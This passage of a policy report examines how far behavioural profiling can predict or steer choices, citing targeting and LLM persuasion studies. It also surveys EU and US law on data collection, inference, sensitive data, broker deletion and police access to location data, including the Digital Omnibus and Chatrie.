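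None of this shows that anyone is auctioning intentions people haven't expressed. Companies' interest in intent is weak evidence that they plan to sell it, because any useful assistant has to work out what its user wants. Predictions may not yet be accurate enough to sell at a high price. Only about one in six of LongNAP's predictions came close to what the person did next, although a single purchase could be easier to predict.

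### How much targeting changes choices

The part of Chaudhary and Penn's argument about steering people depends on how much personal data help change someone's mind. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reported some of the strongest results. The researchers inferred Facebook users' personalities from their "likes", then showed them advertisements that matched or clashed with those personalities. Matching advertisements produced up to 50% more purchases than clashing ones.

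The purchase rate behind that percentage was low. One of the experiments reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or one for every 8,000 people. At that rate, a 50% improvement means roughly one extra purchase for every 16,000 people. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) pointed out in a reply that Facebook's software selected who saw each advertisement rather than assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

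Experiments on whether personal data makes language models more persuasive give mixed results. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a human or the model. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human debaters when it was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, but not without them. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that messages written for the individual reader persuaded no better than general ones. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), a study of nearly 77,000 people, found that personalisation increased persuasion by less than one percentage point.

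These studies make it unlikely that a profile gives a company control over someone's decisions. But they mostly tested political opinions and used a few facts about each person, not months of behaviour. The results may not apply to everyday purchases, because selling someone a cinema ticket doesn't require changing their convictions.

A company can also profit from predicting a choice without changing it. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on Meta's platforms. When Meta selected audiences without data on what people did on other sites and apps, the median cost of winning an additional customer rose by about a third. Behavioural data are therefore valuable to advertisers, including small businesses that can't afford to reach everyone. Some users also benefit when they discover a product they are glad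 to have bought.

The Cagliari airport app was meant to bring similar benefits by offering travellers vouchers for the airport's shops. Salis reports that many travellers used it in the four months it ran, but the tests didn't show whether anyone found a better place to have lunch or spent more than they had meant to.

An assistant that can act for its user may not need to persuade them as much as an advertisement would. If it has already found a film, chosen a cinema and filled in the payment details, the user only has to approve the purchase. A cinema that paid to be chosen would benefit whenever the user didn't bother to look for another.

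## What the law says about collection, inference and sale

The Texas settlements bind only Samsung and LG, and the federal order on driving data binds only General Motors. General laws reach many more companies, but most of them regulate just one stage between the sensor and the buyer:

| Rule | Stage | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | All stages | In force since 2018; changes under negotiation |
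| ePrivacy Directive, Article 5(3), EU | Reading data from a device | In force; changes under negotiation |
| Maryland Online Data Privacy Act | Collection and sale | Applies to data processing since April 2026 |
| Data Act, EU | Users' access to data | In force since September 2025; changes under negotiation |
| Cyber Resilience Act, EU | Security | Reporting duties since September 2026; main duties from December 2027 |
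| AI Act bans, EU | Inference | In force since February 2025 |
| Delete Act, California | Sale by brokers | Brokers must process central deletion requests since August 2026 |
| Fourth Amendment, US | Police access | Covers even short phone location histories since June 2026 |

### Consent and purpose in Europe

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data. The EU's Court of Justice treats this list as exhaustive (Thomas Helbing, *CJEU, Judgment of 1 August 2022, C-184/20, Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*). Companies that handle behavioural data mostly rely on consent, on a contract that requires the data, or on a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own.

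Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A television that owners have to reset before they can withdraw consent, like the Vizio set, would not meet the withdrawal requirement. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent.

Purpose limitation requires a company to name a specific purpose when it collects data, and prohibits it from later using the data for an incompatible one. Data minimisation restricts the company to the data it needs for that purpose. A navigation service may use a driver's route to give directions, but would need a new justification to sell the route to an insurer. It should also delete the route when it no longer needs it. These rules are weakened because the company words the purpose itself, and a regulator has to show that a phrase like "improving our services"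 is too vague.

People can demand that a company erase their data when the company no longer needs it, when they withdraw consent and the company has no other legal ground for using it, or when they successfully object to its use. They can always stop direct marketing by objecting.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would make it easier to train AI on such data. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that developers often already claim a legitimate interest in training, although this is legally disputed. A new article would confirm that they can claim one. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026 and supports this change. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that people would keep a right to object. But someone recorded by another person's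 doorbell could object only after finding out that a company was training on the recording.

### Reading data from a device

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, best known for cookie banners, requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device or reads information from it. The exceptions are when this is strictly necessary to transmit a message or to provide a service the user has explicitly requested. The rule covers phones and televisions as well as browsers, and it applies even if the information isn't personal.

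European consent rules are stricter than the permission systems on phones. Android lets an app read the accelerometer without asking the user, but in Europe an app that uploads those readings for advertising still needs consent. A television that uploads viewing fingerprints for advertising needs it too.

The Commission wanted to move the ePrivacy rule for personal data into the GDPR and make websites respect a refusal that people set once in their browser. Its reasons included people's fatigue with consent requests and uneven enforcement between countries, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. The Council rejected both changes. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, the Council's text keeps the ePrivacy rule but lists six purposes that need no consent, including measuring advertisements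 matched only to the page someone is reading. If someone refused, a site could not ask them again for four months.

These are still proposals. Rudl reports that the European Parliament should settle its position in February 2027, after which the institutions have to negotiate a final text.

Much will depend on how narrowly lawmakers write the exemptions. One exemption covers audience measurement, and a television maker might try to claim it for its viewing data. The campaign network EDRi (2026) wants the law to ban permanent identifiers, fingerprinting and any reuse of data collected under this exemption. Under those conditions, a broadcaster could still count viewers but could not build a viewing history for each household.

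### Maryland's limit on collection

Most American state privacy laws let a company collect what it reasonably needs for the purposes it discloses, so a company can collect more by disclosing more purposes. Roughly half the states have no comprehensive privacy law, according to HeySoCal's *One request to delete your data from every registered data broker*.

Maryland instead limits collection to what is reasonably necessary for a product or service "requested by the consumer to whom the data pertains". Collection of sensitive data, including health data, biometric data and precise location, must be strictly necessary. Companies may not sell sensitive data even if the customer agrees, so a Maryland driver's signature at the dealership wouldn't allow a carmaker to sell that driver's precise locations.

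The wording could also help bystanders, perhaps more than legislators intended. A courier has not requested anything from the maker of a customer's doorbell, so on a literal reading the maker has no basis for collecting the courier's faceprint. Courts may not accept that reading, especially where the maker can invoke a security exception. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so a courier couldn't sue under it.

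### What owners can get from their devices

The EU Data Act gives users of connected products, whether they own, rent or lease them, a right to the data those products generate. The company holding the data must supply them free of charge and, if the user asks, send them to another business, such as an independent garage. Products placed on the market since 12 September 2026 must let users get the data directly where relevant and technically feasible.

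The right covers raw and lightly processed data but not the conclusions a company draws from that data. A driver could get a record of speeds and braking, but would have to use the GDPR's separate right of access to ask for a risk score. The Council also wants stronger protection for trade secrets, which Rijo reports was a German demand. That could give manufacturers another reason to refuse requests for data.

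Easier access also creates a risk within families. An estranged husband who holds the title to a car may count as its user even if his wife drives it. The Data Act therefore requires a valid ground under the GDPR before a company gives a user someone else's personal data. This should stop the husband from getting his wife's location data, provided the manufacturer knows who is driving.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for manufacturers of connected products. When its main duties take effect, these products will need secure default settings, protection for stored and transmitted data, and security updates, normally for at least five years. They will be allowed to process only the data they need for their intended purpose, and users must be able to delete their data permanently. Since September 2026, manufacturers who learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product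 have had to report it within 24 hours.

The apps that sent home Wi-Fi passwords unencrypted would presumably break these rules. Most cars fall under separate security rules, however.

### When a guess counts as personal data

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This can include an opinion or a guess, even a wrong one. If an employer's software records that a named employee probably wants to resign, that note is personal data.

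It is harder to determine whether a record with a pseudonym is personal data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that such records are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, collected comments from shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte under pseudonyms. If Deloitte had no realistic means of identifying the writers, the comments might not be personal data in its hands.

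But the agency itself could identify them. The court ruled that the agency's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on whether the agency could identify them when it collected the comments, not on whether Deloitte could do so later.

This means the operator of the airport app in Cagliari would have to tell travellers about a transfer even if it replaced their names with codes. A shop that received the records might argue that they weren't personal data in its hands. That argument is fairly weak for long behavioural records, since a few places and times can single out most people, but it is stronger for a record of a single purchase.

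According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission proposed to write this approach into the GDPR, so that pseudonymised data would not be personal for a company without the means to re-identify people. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council kept the existing definition and added rules on pseudonymisation, while Rijo calls the Council's definition "relative". Both descriptions can be right, because the court already interprets the existing definition as relative.

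California's privacy law explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask to see these inferences, even if the company drew them from public information.

### When a guess counts as sensitive

The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveal certain facts about a person, including their health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. It forbids processing these data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

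A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required people who received public funds to declare their interests. The authorities published these declarations online, and they could include the name of the person's spouse or partner. In August 2022 the Court of Justice ruled in Case C-184/20 that publishing the name involved sensitive data, because readers could infer the person's sexual orientation from it. The court's test covers what someone can discover through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction", as quoted in IAPP's *A view from Brussels*.

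Two later rulings took a similarly broad view. In 2023, in a case about Meta, the court held that data on visits to websites and apps on sensitive subjects can itself be sensitive, even if what it suggests about the user is wrong and even if the company isn't trying to find that out. In 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if the medicines are only probably for the customer.

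Taken literally, this covers almost any long record of behaviour. Step counts can help predict diabetes, and a calendar can reveal a pregnancy. Inside Privacy points out that the 2022 ruling doesn't make clear how far a company must go to check whether its data could reveal sensitive facts. A company might argue that its data reveal nothing sensitive because it doesn't publish them and forbids staff to infer sensitive facts from them. European regulators' guidance on cameras was also narrower, treating footage as sensitive only when someone uses it to deduce a sensitive fact.

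A practical test for health data would be whether the company or a likely recipient could infer something about a person's health from it with ordinary effort. A year of locations would usually meet this test, but one evening's use of a lamp would not. The test would be more practical than treating every lamp log as health data, which regulators can't enforce, or considering only the company's declared intention, which lets it collect everything and make the inference later.

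A leaked draft of the Omnibus would have limited the strongest protection to data that reveal a sensitive fact directly. The Commission dropped that idea before publishing its proposal. White reports that the Council would still allow some uses of sensitive data, with safeguards, for AI training and biometric identity checks.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects people better against misuse of the data they supply than against the conclusions companies draw about them. An employee can correct a wrong address by showing a bill, but can't easily prove that they don't intend to resign.

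Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a duty to justify "high-risk" inferences in advance. These are inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. The company would have to explain:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is acceptable and relevant to the decision;
- whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

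The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference. For example, the system that flags employees who may be about to leave is right in only 15% of its alerts. An employer who used it to deny promotions would find it very hard to meet the last requirement, though the alerts might be reliable enough for deciding whom to ask about their workload.

Under the proposal, companies would have to document many more models and might have to reveal trade secrets. Someone would also have to decide which inferences are acceptable, and statistics can't settle that. Even so, the duty seems reasonable for an insurer or employer, who can otherwise leave other people to suffer the consequences of a wrong guess.

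No such right exists, but the Court of Justice has provided parts of it. In 2023 it ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In February 2025 it ruled that people subject to automated decisions can demand an understandable explanation of how the system used their data. A driving score that largely determined someone's insurance could plausibly fall under both rulings. The company would then have to explain the score, but would not have to show in advance that it predicts accidents.

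### What the AI Act forbids

The EU's AI Act goes further for a few inferences and bans them outright:

- **Emotions.** Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.
- **Biometric categories.** Nobody may use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. There are exceptions for tasks such as labelling lawfully acquired data.
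- **Crime.** Nobody may use AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based only on profiling or personality traits. Software may still support a human assessment that rests on objective facts linked to criminal activity.

The bans are narrower than they sound because the Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, which include faces, voices and ways of moving. The Commission's guidelines therefore exclude emotions inferred from the content of written text. A General User Model that inferred from emails that someone was unhappy at work would probably fall outside the ban. The definition also mentions "intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions.

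The ban on biometric categories also doesn't cover guessing someone's politics from their neighbourhood, because an address isn't biometric. The word "only" creates a loophole in the crime rule, since a police force could add another fact to the profile and argue that the ban no longer applied.

The 2026 changes to the Act left these bans in place. Parliament approved the changes in June, along with a new ban on apps that create fake nude images (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). According to Cornelißen, the postponed deadlines for other parts of the Act took effect in July.

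### Guesses made and discarded on the device

An inference that never leaves the device is harder to regulate. Suppose a television infers that its owner is ill, shows an advertisement for medicine and deletes the inference a second later. The owner's rights of access and erasure are then of little use, because no record remains to see or erase.

The GDPR may still apply, because it covers even brief processing. It is harder to decide who is responsible. A manufacturer that only sells a program is not automatically responsible for what the buyer does with it. But the Court of Justice has held that an organisation can share responsibility without having access to the data if it helps to decide why and how the data is processed. The television's maker in this example would probably meet that test, because it chose to target the advertisement.

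The GDPR's household exemption covers most purely personal activities, but not everything people do at home. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a Czech man's security camera fell outside the household exemption because it also recorded the public street. The owner of a similar doorbell camera therefore has legal duties towards passers-by, though probably few owners know this. ePrivacy rules protect the user or subscriber of the equipment, so they do little for people recorded by someone else's equipment.

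### Lighter or stricter rules

Companies reasonably complain that the rules overlap. The marketing association FEDMA (2026) argues that the GDPR already requires a proper purpose when data is collected, so a separate rule for reading data from a device adds complexity without protecting people better. It wants to allow access without consent for a limited set of low-risk uses. In a joint statement published by egta (2026), media companies say that limits on asking for consent would reduce their digital revenue.

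Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the Council has weakened the reform and left more power to the regulators whose strict interpretations made it necessary. The Irish minister Thomas Byrne, whose government led the Council's negotiations, expects the changes to cut costs and encourage innovation.

EDRi thinks a single rule for devices is simpler because nobody has to decide first whether the data are personal. This argument is strong for behavioural data, because an accelerometer reading means almost nothing when an app collects it, and the company may only later turn it into a health prediction. A rule based on the company's purpose also works only if outsiders can check that purpose, which they could rarely do with the encrypted traffic from televisions.

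Critics also question the evidence for the reform. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) calls it deregulation "sold as simplification". Germany, which often sided with industry in the negotiations, wanted an impact assessment first and voted against the Council's text with Austria and Estonia. Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) cites a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used requests for their data to defend their rights at work. Berjon's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* adds that businesses invest more readily when rules are clear and enforcement is predictable.

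The two sides disagree less about simple audience counts than about profiles. Showing fewer consent banners for harmless measurement would reduce privacy only a little, as long as nobody can use the exemption to track people from one day to the next.

Enforcement has been uneven. The privacy group noyb calculated in 2025 that only 1.3% of cases before European data protection authorities had ended in a fine. The authorities didn't necessarily ignore the rest, since some complaints are unfounded and others end in a settlement. Some fines are large. In October 2026, *Digitaler Omnibus* reported a record fine for a Microsoft subsidiary over sensitive data from Grindr.

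### Deleting data held by California's brokers

A right to erasure is of little use to someone who doesn't know which companies have their data. California's Delete Act therefore requires data brokers to register every year and disclose whether they collect data such as precise locations, and whether they shared data with law enforcement or AI developers. Since January 2026, residents have been able to send one deletion request to all registered brokers through DROP, a system run by the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy. There are over 600 registered brokers, according to the agency's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026).

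Since 1 August, brokers have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days and then act on them within 90 days, according to JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*. If a broker later acquires the person's data again, it must delete them again, as Privacy Rights Clearinghouse explains. People can add the identifiers of their phones, televisions and cars to a request, which matters because a broker may hold a location history under an advertising ID with no name to match.

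About 450,000 people had submitted deletion requests by August, according to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*. Clym reports that only about 30% of registered brokers were processing requests in the first week. Some of the others may have been using the 45 days the law allows, so the figure is at most an early sign of non-compliance.

Other evidence points to worse compliance. TechInformed describes a 2026 study of 522 registered brokers, which found that only 9.2%, or about 48, fully met the transparency requirements. An audit of 250 brokers' own request procedures found that 43% made it impossible to exercise all the required rights. The central system bypasses some of those obstacles, but it still depends on brokers registering honestly. CalPrivacy warns in *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) that brokers have been filing incorrect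 information.

A broker can be fined $200 per day for each deletion request it fails to process, according to Fenwick, so one that ignored requests from 450,000 people could owe $90 million for a single day. Fines for failing to register are much smaller. One Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. That equals $200 a day for 182 days, which a large broker could treat as a business expense. Independent audits will not begin until 2028.

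Brokers can also keep information that the government makes public. Data covered by federal credit-reporting law are exempt too, and these probably include the driving reports that insurers bought. A deletion request to brokers doesn't cover the records that carmakers and television makers keep on their own customers. California passed another law in September to strengthen deletion rights, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026).

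### When police need a warrant

The US Fourth Amendment protects against unreasonable searches, which usually means that police need a warrant. Courts had long held that people lose this protection for information they give to a third party, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply that rule to records of which phone masts a person's phone had used. It left open whether police could get records covering a short period without a warrant.

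In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court decided a similar question about much more precise data. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant, which starts from a place instead of a suspect. Google first had to supply location data, without users' names, for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Police narrowed the list, and Google gave them two hours of movements for the remaining phones, including movements outside the 150-metre radius. Google then identified three users, including Okello Chatrie.

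On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's data was a search (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*). Google's Location History recorded an average of 720 positions a day, against 101 in the *Carpenter* records, and was accurate to about 20 metres. The government argued that two hours of monitoring was too short to matter, but the court answered that even brief monitoring can reveal someone's religion, politics or relationships.

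The court also rejected the argument that Chatrie had voluntarily given Google a record of his movements. It noted that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn the feature on, often warning that their devices would not "work correctly" without it.

Under *Chatrie*, police can still ask a judge for a geofence warrant, and bystanders near a crime may still appear in the results. Google has moved Location History from its servers to users' phones, so it can no longer run such a search on new records. That change may protect people more than the ruling does, but it doesn't affect location data held by other apps.

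*Chatrie* also doesn't settle whether an agency can buy the same kind of data without a warrant. Crocker and Lynch (2026) stress in *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data* that people can expect privacy in data that reveal their movements. That expectation doesn't obviously disappear when an agency pays for the data. But Google handed over its data under a legal order, while a broker sells voluntarily to many customers. That difference supports the agencies' argument that they don't need a warrant for data anyone can buy.

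Legislators could close this gap without waiting for the courts. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 that would have required a warrant for such purchases, but the Senate didn't vote on it. Montana restricted purchases by its own authorities in 2025. Maryland's ban on selling precise locations applies to the seller, so it also keeps the data from private buyers, whom the Fourth Amendment doesn't bind.
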